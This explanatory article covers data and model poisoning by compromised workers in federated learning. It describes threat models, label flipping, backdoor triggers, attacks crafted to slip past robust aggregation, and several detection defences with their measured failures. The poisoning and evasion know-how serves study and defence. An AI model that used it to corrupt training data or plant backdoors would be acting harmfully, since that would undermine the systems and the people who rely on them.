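# Data poisoning by compromised workers in distributed learning: threat models and the limits of detection

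## Workers that contribute data, and how their data can be corrupted

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold. These parties, called workers, may be phones, hospitals, banks or machines in a data centre. Each worker contributes data, or numbers it has computed from its data, and a central server combines the contributions into the model. When the data stay with the workers, the method is called federated learning. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google's keyboard app Gboard uses federated learning to predict the next word, Apple's Siri uses it to recognise speech, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

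A worker can follow every instruction from the server and still push the model in the wrong direction if its data are false. Security researchers call this data poisoning. A corrupted worker is one whose data or messages an attacker controls. How much harm it can do depends on what the attacker controls, what the server can observe, and how much the honest workers differ from one another.

### One round of training

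For present purposes a model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training is the search for values that make the model's errors small. The usual method is gradient descent. In the distributed version that Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, describe, a round has three steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters to the workers.
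2. Each worker runs the model on its own data and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the change its data call for. It sends this gradient back.
3. The server averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small step accordingly.

If θ is the parameters, g₁ to gₙ are the gradients from n workers and γ is the step size, the new parameters are θ − γ(g₁ + … + gₙ)/n. The update subtracts the gradients because they point towards greater error.

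Suppose the model is a single number, an estimate of the average temperature in a region, and three workers hold readings that average 18, 20 and 22 degrees. With the usual squared-error measure, each worker's gradient is the current estimate minus its own average. If the server starts at 10, the gradients are −8, −10 and −12, and their mean is −10. A step size of 0.5 moves the estimate to 15, the next round moves it to 17.5, and it approaches 20, where the three gradients cancel. If somebody tampers with the third worker's readings so that they average 40, the model settles at 26 instead, even though the worker computes its gradients correctly and sends them on time.

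In federated systems, as Shejwalkar and colleagues describe them, the server picks n workers from a larger population for each round. Each worker trains the model on its own data for several passes, then sends the difference between its final parameters and the ones it received. The server averages these differences in place of gradients. In every variant, the server receives only the messages. It has no access to the workers' data and no control over them, as Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*.

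### When workers send the data themselves

In many systems, contributors instead hand over their records and the server does all the training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, lists three real cases of poisoning, all of this kind. In 2016, users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, and the company withdrew it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. In the third case, somebody submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, which caused that ransomware family to be misclassified.

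Here the server holds every record, so it can search for duplicates, compare a label with the item it describes, and delete what looks wrong. A federated server can do none of this. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey, also notes that a malicious data provider in an ordinary data centre often supplies its data once, before training begins, whereas a federated worker that takes part repeatedly can watch the model change and adjust. That is the typical case, though the operators of Tay, the Gmail filter and VirusTotal kept updating their models on new submissions, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that the attackers relied on this.

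### Data poisoning and model poisoning

The NIST taxonomy defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying records. In model poisoning, the adversary controls the model and its parameters, which in federated learning means sending malicious updates to the server. Farhadkhani and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply, by whether the worker follows the prescribed algorithm. Under data poisoning, the worker follows it correctly but on data from the wrong distribution, while under model poisoning the worker may deviate from it in any way. They call this a Byzantine failure, a term from distributed computing for a component that can behave arbitrarily.

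Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because a model poisoner can send any list of numbers, including any gradient that a worker could compute from false data. But false data cannot always produce the gradient that a model poisoner sends. In the thermometer example, if the workers' software rejects readings outside the range from −50 to 50 and the estimate is 10, a poisoned dataset can only produce a gradient between −40 and 60, while a model poisoner can send a million. The limit also matters over the whole run, because the pull of false data weakens as the model approaches them. If the other two workers' readings are 18 and 20, a corrupted third worker can raise the estimate to at most about 29.3 with false readings, but could bring it anywhere by inventing gradients.

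A defence that holds against model poisoning therefore also holds against data poisoning, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out for attackers who can see the model. A defence that works against false data may still fail against arbitrary messages. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, for a large class of learning problems, the best guarantee gradient-based training can give against arbitrary messages is, up to constant factors, also the best it can give against false data alone. For these problems, their result counters the objection that defending against arbitrary messages is overkill because a real worker knows little about the rest of the system and could hardly choose the worst possible message.

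*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), another survey, uses the term "data poisoning" differently, counting a worker that alters its model parameters as a data poisoner. Figures for "data poisoning" from different papers may therefore describe attackers of quite different strength.

### Wholly bad workers and partly bad data

Farhadkhani and colleagues also distinguish full from partial data poisoning. In full poisoning, the attacker can corrupt all the data held by f of the n workers. In partial poisoning, the attacker can corrupt b of a worker's m records, and nobody knows which b.

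If 100 workers hold 1,000 records each, an attacker can falsify a tenth of the data either by controlling ten workers completely or by planting 100 false records among each worker's 1,000. In the first case, the other 90 workers send clean messages, and a rule that discounts outliers can compare the bad messages against them. In the second, all 100 messages may be skewed in the same direction, and the server can't detect this by comparing them with one another. The false records then have to be filtered out inside each worker, record by record.

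Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, for the same share of corrupted records, workers whose data are entirely corrupted do more harm than workers whose data are partly corrupted when data differ greatly between workers, as they usually do in practice. The harm from partly corrupted data depends on how much the records vary within a single worker. If the system has only one worker, partial corruption is the familiar problem of training on a dataset with some bad records.

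### How a worker comes to be corrupted

Shejwalkar and colleagues call a worker compromised if an adversary owns or controls it, so the attacker may be the worker's owner or someone else who controls it. Where joining is easy, one person can also enrol under many names, which is known as a Sybil attack. A single corrupted worker's influence depends on the setting. One phone among millions may be insignificant, while one hospital in a federation of ten supplies a tenth of the messages.

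The owner may also be honest but have had their account or device hijacked. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (Wei and Liu, 2024) identifies two points when an attacker on the device can reach the data or the update. Most federated systems encrypt data in storage and messages in transit, but a worker must decrypt its data to train on them, and a compromised application or operating system on the same device can then access them. The finished update is also exposed until the worker encrypts it for sending. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the worker encrypts and sends a poisoned update just as it would a clean one.

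An attacker can also corrupt data before a worker obtains it. A hospital may buy labels from a contractor, a company may download part of its training set, and a factory may collect readings from sensors that someone else has tampered with. Vassilev and colleagues report research in which an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. In these cases the worker's owner is honest and the worker's software is intact, so the attacker can only poison data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* likewise classifies data poisoning as an attack that outsiders or insiders can carry out, and model poisoning as one that requires an insider.

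Broken preprocessing code and careless labelling can also produce false data, without any attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a server inspecting only messages cannot distinguish a deliberate attempt to lower accuracy from an arbitrary fault.

### What the attacker wants

The attacker's simplest aim is to make the model worse at everything. NIST calls this an availability attack because it eventually makes the model unusable, while much of the research literature calls it an untargeted attack. One crude method is label flipping, in which the attacker keeps the items but changes their labels, for example by labeling pictures of cats as "dog". Vassilev and colleagues warn that label flipping may require corrupting a large percentage of the records.

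In targeted poisoning, the attacker has the narrower aim of making the model give the wrong answer on a small number of chosen inputs and behave normally otherwise.

A backdoor makes a model err on inputs that contain a particular pattern. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model then classifies pictures of green cars as birds when they carry the mark. The attacker must therefore be able to tamper with inputs after training as well as before. Semantic backdoors do not require tampering after training, because the trigger is a feature that occurs naturally in the inputs. For example, the model might classify every green car as a bird.

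These aims overlap. A "targeted" attack does general damage if the feature that triggers the error appears in every test picture. The attacks still differ in how easily a server notices them. Vassilev and colleagues regard availability attacks as usually detectable, since accuracy falls visibly, and targeted ones as notoriously hard to defend against. Shejwalkar and colleagues think untargeted attacks can also go unnoticed for a long time in a running service. These views can both be right, because a collapse in accuracy is obvious even though a loss of a point or two could have many harmless causes.

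The attacker may also be unable to choose the labels. Someone who uploads files to a malware service, for instance, controls the files but not their labels, which come from antivirus software. Attacks under this restriction are called clean-label poisoning. In federated learning, a worker that holds its own data normally supplies both the items and the labels, so the restriction seldom applies unless an outside body certifies the labels.

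### What the attacker knows

The NIST taxonomy divides attackers' knowledge into three levels. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system and can at most query the trained model. A gray-box attacker has any level of knowledge between these two.

In federated learning, the server sends the model's parameters to the workers, so an attacker who controls a single worker can read them whenever that worker takes part. If the worker takes part only occasionally, the attacker's copy is out of date in between, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls a stale white box. Under NIST's stricter definition, this is still a gray-box attacker, because the attacker cannot see the other workers' data.

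Theorists often assume an attacker who knows far more than a real one is likely to. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018), the adversary knows the full state of the server and every worker, and reads every message before choosing its own. It still cannot impersonate honest workers or alter the server. This assumption is useful for proving guarantees, because a rule that withstands such an adversary also withstands one that knows less. But an attack that succeeds only with that much knowledge is weak evidence of risk to a real system.

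### Means, medians and trimmed means

El Mhamdi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a single all-knowing corrupted worker can fully control the result of plain averaging, or of any other fixed weighting of the messages. For example, if four honest workers send 1, 1, 2 and 2, the fifth can make the average −5 by sending −31.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Two simple rules are the median and the trimmed mean. Each message is a list of numbers, and the server applies the rule to each position in the list separately. The median takes the middle value. For the trimmed mean, the server sorts the values from the n messages, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2f, where f is the number of corrupted workers the server wants to withstand.

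With f = 1, the rules give the following results:

| Messages | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 (honest workers only) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 50 | 11.2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.67 |

When one worker sends 50, trimming lowers the result from 11.2 to 1.67, close to the honest average of 1.5. When it sends 3, trimming makes little difference, because the plain mean is only 0.3 too high and trimming still leaves an error of 0.17. Poisoned data might well produce a message like 3, since a worker that computes its gradient by the rules will often send a value near the others. An honest worker with unusual data might also send a 3, and then the right answer is 1.8 and trimming moves the server away from it. The server can't tell from the five numbers which case it is.

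The median can withstand the corruption of fewer than half of the workers. Beyond that point, corrupted workers are the majority, and no rule that only compares messages can help. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) calculates the remaining error for both the median and the trimmed mean. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the trimmed mean's error has two parts. The first is the corrupted share of workers divided by the square root of the number of records per worker, and the second is one divided by the square root of the total number of records in the system. The second part is ordinary sampling error, which would exist without an attack. If 10% of workers are corrupted and each worker has 10,000 records, the first part is 0.1/100, or 0.001.

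The formula means that the more records each worker holds, the more closely honest gradients agree, and the less a corrupted message can differ from them before it stands out. But more records will not bring honest gradients together unless all honest workers draw their data from the same source.

Model size is another difficulty. Modern models have millions of parameters or more, and *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes both rules as simple and fast but less than optimal when the list of numbers is long. Rules that judge a message by its overall distance from the others can also miss a large error in a single position. Suppose two honest gradients differ by 0.01 in each of a million positions, so the distance between them is 10. A message that matches one of them everywhere except in a single position, where it is off by 10, is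 the same distance from it. El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that training can converge, as the theorems guarantee, and still produce a useless model. So model poisoning doesn't have to look like the 50 in the table either. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that messages in more recent attacks can also have plausible values and directions and still degrade the model.

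Robust aggregation can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with 1,000 workers whose data differed, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy for both plain averaging and the trimmed mean, and 84.2% for the median.

### Four places for a defence

Trimming acts on the messages, but a defender can also act earlier, on the data, or later, on the finished model, and can record where the data came from.

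Data-filtering defences try to remove bad records before training. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early method that adds a record provisionally and discards it if the model's accuracy falls; later methods look for outliers or clusters. All of them must be run by someone who can see the records. The server can do this if workers send it their data, but in federated learning the worker has to filter its own records. Filtering is then a reasonable precaution against tainted data from a supplier, but gives no protection if the worker's owner is malicious.

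Besides taking medians or trimmed means of the workers' messages, the server can shrink any update above a certain size, or train a reference model on a small trusted dataset and give more weight to workers whose updates point the same way as the reference model's. Raj P V and colleagues note that methods which check updates often need such extra data or special hardware, which are not always available. Checking updates can also conflict with privacy. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a form of cryptography that shows the server only the combined update, so the server cannot filter individual ones.

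The finished model can be tested regardless of how it was trained. The server can measure its accuracy on held-out data, or ask selected workers to test it on their own data and discard an update if most of them report a problem. These tests reveal general damage if the test data are representative, but they may miss a backdoor because ordinary test data do not contain its trigger. Specialised tools try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. According to the NIST taxonomy, these tools generally assume a fixed pattern, while newer backdoors use patterns that vary with the input or features that occur naturally.

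The last place for a defence is provenance, the evidence of where data came from, who handled them and whether anyone changed them. Vassilev and colleagues recommend it particularly against targeted poisoning, where the other defences are weakest. Methods include access controls, tamper-resistant ledgers and cryptographic proofs that a worker trained as instructed, though a worker that trained correctly on false data would pass such a proof. Provenance records also help after an attack, in what NIST calls poison forensics, which traces an error in the running system back to the training samples responsible. The server can then identify the worker only if it knows who supplied those samples.

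## Flipped labels in federated image classification

Flipping labels takes little skill. An attacker can do it from a compromised worker without knowing the model's design, altering the training software or seeing other workers' data. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues measured how much damage such workers can do and proposed a way to find them in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020).

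### Damage to one class

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothes. Each dataset has ten classes. The training pictures were divided at random among 50 workers, so every worker held a similar mixture. Training ran for 200 rounds, with five workers taking part in each. Between 2% and 50% of the workers were corrupted. Each corrupted worker relabelled all its pictures of one class (the source class) as another (the target class), for example dogs as cats or coats as shirts.

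The attack greatly reduced recall for the source class, meaning the share of that class's test pictures that the model labelled correctly. When corrupted workers relabelled dogs as cats, recall for dogs fell by 3 percentage points with 4% of workers corrupted, by 8 points with 10%, by 25 with 20% and by 69 with 40%. At 40% the model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4% because it still did about as well on the other classes. With 10% of workers corrupted, recall for the eight classes outside the attack changed by no more than 0.34 points in total. An operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack, and in a system with 100 classes the drop in overall accuracy would be roughly a tenth as large.

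The classes most at risk are hard to guess. Without an attack, the model mistook dogs for cats 200 times in the test set and aeroplanes for birds only 16 times, but relabelling aeroplanes as birds often did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats.

When the corrupted workers stopped after round 75, the model recovered and usually performed as well as it would have without an attack. When they were active late in training, the result depended heavily on which workers took part in the last round. If at least one of them was corrupted, recall for the source class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST. With five corrupted workers out of 50 and a random draw of five, that happens about 42% of the time.

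Tolpegin and colleagues find the corrupted workers by examining a small part of each update. The classifier's final layer has one neuron per class, which produces the model's score for that class. The server picks a class it suspects is under attack and, over many rounds, collects the part of each update that belongs to that class's neuron. It then applies principal component analysis, which reduces each long list of numbers to a few while keeping as much of the variation as possible, and plots each update as a point. The corrupted workers' points formed a separate cluster, even when only 2% of workers were corrupted. A server that doesn't suspect a particular class can repeat the procedure for every class.

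Detection was easy in these plots, though, because all the workers held random samples of the same data. Honest updates differed only by chance, so false labels were the only source of systematic differences.

### Clustering the gradients of two neurons

In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) explain why the last layer is the right place to look for signs of the attack. Their defence, later published as LFighter, uses the neurons of both the source and the target class.

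Each output neuron's error is the probability the model assigns to its class, minus 1 if that class is the label. Suppose the model assigns a picture of a dog a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". An honest worker computes an error of −0.3 for the dog neuron and 0.2 for the cat neuron. A worker that has relabelled the picture as a cat computes 0.7 and −0.8. The signs are reversed on these two neurons, and the errors on all the others are identical. As training continues, the other errors shrink because all workers label those classes the same way, while the errors on the dog and cat neurons stay large.

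In a large model, this difference barely shows in the update as a whole. Jebreel and colleagues trained a model with about 11 million parameters twice on the same worker's data, once with true labels and once with flipped ones. The angle between the two complete updates was only 0.41 degrees, but for the two relevant neurons alone it was 115 degrees. Medians and trimmed means treat all parameters alike, which is also why they did worse on CIFAR-10 as the number of attackers grew.

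LFighter uses the difference as follows:

1. The server adds up the size of the workers' gradients at each output neuron and picks the two neurons with the largest totals as the likely source and target.
2. It takes every worker's gradients for those two neurons and sorts the workers into two clusters.
3. It scores each cluster by multiplying its share of the workers by a measure of how far its members' directions spread, and discards the cluster with the lower score.
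4. It averages the updates of the remaining workers.

The defence gives a small, tight cluster a low score, on the assumption that attackers who all make the same false change will resemble one another more closely than honest workers do. On CIFAR-10, with identical or mildly uneven data, the defence held even when half the workers were attackers.

Step 2 always produces two clusters and step 3 always discards one, even when there is no attack. If all the honest workers hold similar data, losing a few of them does little harm, but if their data differ, the clusters may separate two groups of honest workers, and the model loses what it would have learned from the smaller group.

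Jebreel and colleagues have a separate procedure for the extreme case where each worker holds only one class. The server forms clusters, with their number determined by the data, then looks for two clusters whose largest gradient is at the same neuron and discards the smaller. This works if the attackers are fewer than the honest workers who hold the target class. It worked in the test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where attackers relabelled 7s as 1s and ten of the 100 workers held genuine 1s. But the procedure also discards any worker that has no close neighbour. If only one worker held each class, it would therefore treat every worker as suspicious. The paper's claim that the defence works regardless of how the data are distributed is too broad.

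### An honest minority that looks like an attacker

Trimming has the same weakness. Suppose four honest workers send 0, 0, 0 and 10, and a corrupted worker sends −1. The target is the mean of the honest values, which is 2.5. The plain mean of all five values is 1.8. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values, −1 and 10, and averages the rest, which gives 0. Trimming removes the corrupted value, but the result is more than three times as far from the target as the plain mean, because trimming also removes the only honest value that differs from the others.

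If the honest workers instead send 2, 2, 3 and 3, their mean is still 2.5, and the corrupted worker's −1 still lowers the plain mean to 1.8. The trimmed mean is now 2.33, which is much closer to 2.5 than the plain mean is. Only the spread of the honest workers' values has changed, since the attack is the same.

The first case arises naturally in image classification. If only one worker has pictures of the digit 7, only that worker's gradients push the model towards predicting "7". The other workers' gradients push it slightly the other way, since none of their pictures are 7s. The worker whose data could train the model to recognise the digit is therefore the outlier at the neuron for 7.

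The plain mean does well here only because the corrupted worker sent −1 rather than an enormous number, so whether averaging is reasonable depends on how extreme a message false labels can produce.

### The limit on what false labels can do

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, answer this question with two quantities. The first, ξ (xi), measures heterogeneity as the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient and the average honest gradient. The second, A, measures the disturbance as the largest distance between a corrupted worker's gradient and that average. In the example with 10 and −1, ξ is 7.5 and A is 3.5.

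If a worker can send anything, A has no limit, but if the worker can only change labels, A is bounded. In softmax regression, a simple classifier with a single layer, the gradient from one picture is the picture's pixel values multiplied by the neuron errors described above, which lie between −1 and 1 whatever the label. A false label can therefore turn the gradient in the wrong direction, but it cannot make it longer than the pixels allow. This bound depends on the attacker leaving the pictures unchanged.

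Peng and colleagues then compare A with ξ. Let M be the length of the largest average picture held by any worker, treating a picture as a vector of pixel values, and let K be the number of classes. Neither A nor ξ can exceed 2√K × M. If each honest worker holds a single class that no other honest worker has, and the corrupted workers' pictures are no larger than the honest ones, ξ is at least (1 − 1/R)(1 − 1/K) × M, where R is the number of honest workers. With nine honest workers and ten classes, ξ is at least 0.8M and A is at most about 6.3M, so A cannot be more than about eight times ξ, however many labels the attacker falsifies.

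This is what it means for A to be "of the same order" as ξ. In the experiments, the two were nearly equal when each worker held one class, including in neural networks, for which there is no such proof. When all the honest workers hold similar data, ξ is small but A is not, so the two are no longer of the same order.

Peng and colleagues measure the error that remains after long training by the squared length of the average honest gradient, which is zero when further training on the honest workers' data would not change the model. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Peng, Li and Ling show that this error is at most 10δ²A² for the plain mean, where δ = f/n is the corrupted share, and at most 10ρ²ξ² for a robust rule. A smaller ρ means a better rule, because the rule's output is never farther from the honest mean than ρ times the largest honest deviation. When fewer than a third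 of workers are corrupted, no rule can have a ρ smaller than δ/(1 − 2δ).

The five-number example fits these formulas exactly. The corrupted share is 0.2, so the plain mean's error is 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. The trimmed mean's error is 2.5, or ξ/3, and 1/3 = 0.2/(1 − 0.4) is the smallest ρ that any rule can have.

The table below compares the floors when A is of the same order as ξ. The last two columns give each formula's value in units of ξ², without constant factors. Centered clipping shortens any message too far from a reference point before averaging. FABA repeatedly removes the message farthest from the average of those that remain.

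| Rule | Error floor | 10% corrupted | 30% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centered clipping | δξ² | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Plain mean | δ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Lower bound for any rule | δ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The lower bound applies to every method that does not use knowledge of which workers are honest. It equals a constant times δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². The plain mean matches this bound up to a constant factor at any corrupted share, while the formula for FABA grows without limit as the share nears a third, and the formula for the trimmed mean does so as it nears a half. This is compatible with the proof by Farhadkhani and colleagues that robust aggregation is the best possible defence in the worst case, because their attacker can disturb the gradients by any amount.

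A rule may do much better in practice than these guarantees. The table also omits constants that matter. With 10% of workers corrupted, the trimmed mean is only slightly behind the plain mean in the table, but the proved value of ρ for the trimmed mean includes an extra factor of three times the square root of the number of honest workers (or of the number of parameters, if that is smaller). With nine honest workers, this factor makes ρ nine times larger.

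### Ten workers, one of them corrupted

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten workers, one of them corrupted. The classes were numbered 0 to 9, and the corrupted worker changed every label b to 9 − b, so that a 3 became a 6. In a second version of the attack, it used the label with the lowest probability under the current model. They trained softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and a larger network on CIFAR-10.

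The experiments divided the data among workers in three ways. In the first, all workers held random samples of the same data. In the second, the classes were spread somewhat unevenly across workers. In the third, each worker held all the images of one class and no others.

On identical data, the plain mean was clearly the worst rule for softmax regression, but for the neural networks it was about level with most of the others. On mildly uneven data, FABA and LFighter were the best for softmax regression, and those two and the plain mean were the best on CIFAR-10. With one class per worker, the most heterogeneous division, the plain mean was the best in every case, and the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks. The plain mean generally remained the best on this division when two or three of the ten workers were corrupted.

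No rule restored the accuracy reached without an attack, and none could have been expected to when each worker had only one class. Only the corrupted worker had pictures of its class, so the honest data contained no examples of it. Even if the server had identified that worker, it could only have excluded it, which would have left no training examples of the class.

A finer set of tests varied both the unevenness of the data and the strength of the attack. The usual tool for dividing data unevenly is the Dirichlet distribution, which has a parameter, here β, that controls how the classes fall. At β = 5 the workers' data are fairly similar, and at β = 0.01 most workers hold little besides one class. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, for the small network on MNIST:

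| β | Labels flipped by the corrupted worker | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

In the row without flipped labels, where no worker is attacking, the trimmed mean still scores more than 14 points below plain averaging, and FABA and LFighter score almost 8 points below it. These losses come entirely from discarding or discounting honest workers.

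In the middle rows, a good detector can still be far better than plain averaging despite considerable heterogeneity. When the corrupted worker flipped all its labels, LFighter and FABA beat averaging by about 11 points at β = 0.1, and LFighter kept that lead at β = 0.03. But this advantage was not reliable. When the corrupted worker flipped about four-fifths of its labels at β = 0.03, LFighter's accuracy was only 83.1%, while plain averaging reached 91.6%. This is probably because a corrupted worker stands out from the honest ones when all its labels are false, but not when only some are.

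Peng and colleagues recommend the plain mean when the data are sufficiently heterogeneous, or when the disturbance from false labels is comparable to the heterogeneity. A server will find this hard to judge in practice, because ξ and A are both distances from the honest average, and it could compute them only if it already knew which workers were honest. It may know from the application that its workers hold very different data, as with hospitals that treat different diseases, but it must also be confident that an attacker can do nothing worse than change labels.

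### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Newer defences are usually tested on uneven data, but the unevenness tends to be mild. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) has each worker measure the current model's accuracy on its own data and report the result with its update. A model that has learned mostly from true labels will score badly against flipped ones, so a corrupted worker reports a low accuracy. The server lowers its trust in workers that report below-average accuracy, gives their updates less weight, and excludes any whose trust has fallen below a threshold six times.

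In the tests, 40% of the workers were corrupted and swapped labels in pairs, 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on. AntiFLipper identified all the corrupted workers, 40 of the 100 workers on MNIST and 8 of the 20 on CIFAR-10, and excluded no honest ones. On MNIST, the server took about 3 milliseconds per round to combine the updates, compared with 120 for LFighter.

The heterogeneous tests all used a Dirichlet parameter of 1, which Peng and colleagues call mild. Even this reduced the accuracy of some older methods. Averaged over all rounds on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Tolpegin and colleagues' method fell from 70.3% on identical data to 53.6% on uneven data, while AntiFLipper's fell only from 70.1% to 68.2%. Plain averaging reached 47.2% on identical data and 51.0% on uneven data, so it is a poor choice when 40% of workers are corrupted and heterogeneity is only mild. This is consistent with the theory,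 in which the plain mean's floor grows with the square of the corrupted share and is 16 times higher at 40% than at 10% if A stays the same.

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that an honest worker with very unusual data or poor labels may also report low accuracy round after round, and the server could not tell it from an attacker. They also acknowledge that the method depends on truthful reports. A corrupted worker that can replace its accuracy figure with one near the average escapes the penalty, so the defence needs protected software on every worker's device.

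*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) returns to clustering. The server replaces the numbers in each update with letters that stand for ranges of values, which hides small differences and keeps large ones. It then groups the workers by similarity. Unlike LFighter, it can find only one group and exclude nobody. If it finds more than one, it divides the workers into two groups and treats the smaller as malicious. A second stage combines the remaining updates with a robust rule, in case some attackers got through. Mármol Campos and colleagues tested label flipping and several kinds of model poisoning, all on heterogeneous data, and report better detection and accuracy than earlier defences. But because FLAegis assumes the smaller group is malicious, it too risks excluding an honest minority with distinctive data.

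*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the case for plain averaging to systems with no server, in which each worker exchanges models only with its neighbours in a network. It shows that the shape of the network affects the error of robust rules but not that of a suitably weighted mean. A robust rule must tolerate the corrupted share in each worker's own neighbourhood, which can be much higher than the overall share. Even if only one worker in ten is corrupted, an honest worker with two neighbours may receive one of the three models it combines, counting its own, from the attacker. The paper tests this on two networks of ten workers, each holding MNIST images of a single digit, with one worker's labels flipped. The weighted mean did well on both networks, while all five robust rules did worse than it on one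 of them.

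## Phone-scale federated learning and the share of workers an attacker can control

Most of the label-flipping experiments used between 10 and 100 workers, and many corrupted at least a tenth of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, asked whether an attacker could control that share of the workers in a deployed system.

Federated learning systems can be divided into two kinds. A cross-device system trains on between a thousand and ten billion phones or similar devices, and the server picks a small fraction of them for each round. A cross-silo system joins 2 to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. Earlier work on untargeted attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 workers, used all of them in every round and corrupted 20% to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a 25% share would control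 250 million phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could plausibly control at most 0.1% of phones for data poisoning and at most 0.01% for model poisoning. These limits are expert judgements drawn from surveys and from discussions among practitioners, not counts of corrupted phones.

### The price of a corrupted phone

The upper limit on the share of workers an attacker can control is ten times lower for model poisoning than for data poisoning. This is because a model poisoner has to break into each phone, replace its updates and keep control for many rounds, while a data poisoner only has to get false data onto it.

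Shejwalkar and colleagues list three ways an attacker can gain control of phones. The attacker can buy them for about $25 each and take over their operating systems, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build one through a flaw in a popular app. The attacker must then evade Android's checks for malware and abuse, and pay engineers to keep up with frequent changes to the training code. Someone with that much control over people's phones could instead steal passwords or commit bank fraud.

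At $25 a phone, 0.01% of a billion phones costs $2.5 million and 25% costs more than $6 billion. For an app with a million users, 0.01% is 100 phones, which cost $2,500, and 10% costs $2.5 million. Engineering costs don't shrink in proportion, but the argument from price is still much stronger for Gboard than for a small app. The paper applies the same percentages to both.

### How often a corrupted phone takes part

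Suppose a system has a million phones, 0.1% of them are corrupted, and the server picks 1,000 at random for each round. On average, one corrupted phone takes part per round. The chance that a round has no corrupted phones is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. About 26% of rounds have two or more, and a round with more than ten occurs roughly once in 100 million. In the federation of ten hospitals, one corrupted member takes part in every round.

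Random selection leaves the attacker's average share at 0.1% of messages, whether the server picks 50 phones or 5,000. That average matters most when the attacker supplies false data, especially if they can only change labels, because that restriction limits how far each update can go wrong. For model poisoning, the number of rounds with no corrupted phone matters more, because under plain averaging a single enormous message can ruin the model.

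However, real systems do not pick phones uniformly at random. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a training method that Google chose partly because it does not need uniform sampling. If corrupted phones were available ten times as often as honest ones, about ten would take part in each round of the example, and almost every round would include at least one.

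### Plain averaging and robust rules at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their ceilings on FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping records). They report these accuracies, in per cent, for plain averaging:

| Dataset | Workers | Picked per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% corrupted | Model poisoning, 0.01% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
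| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

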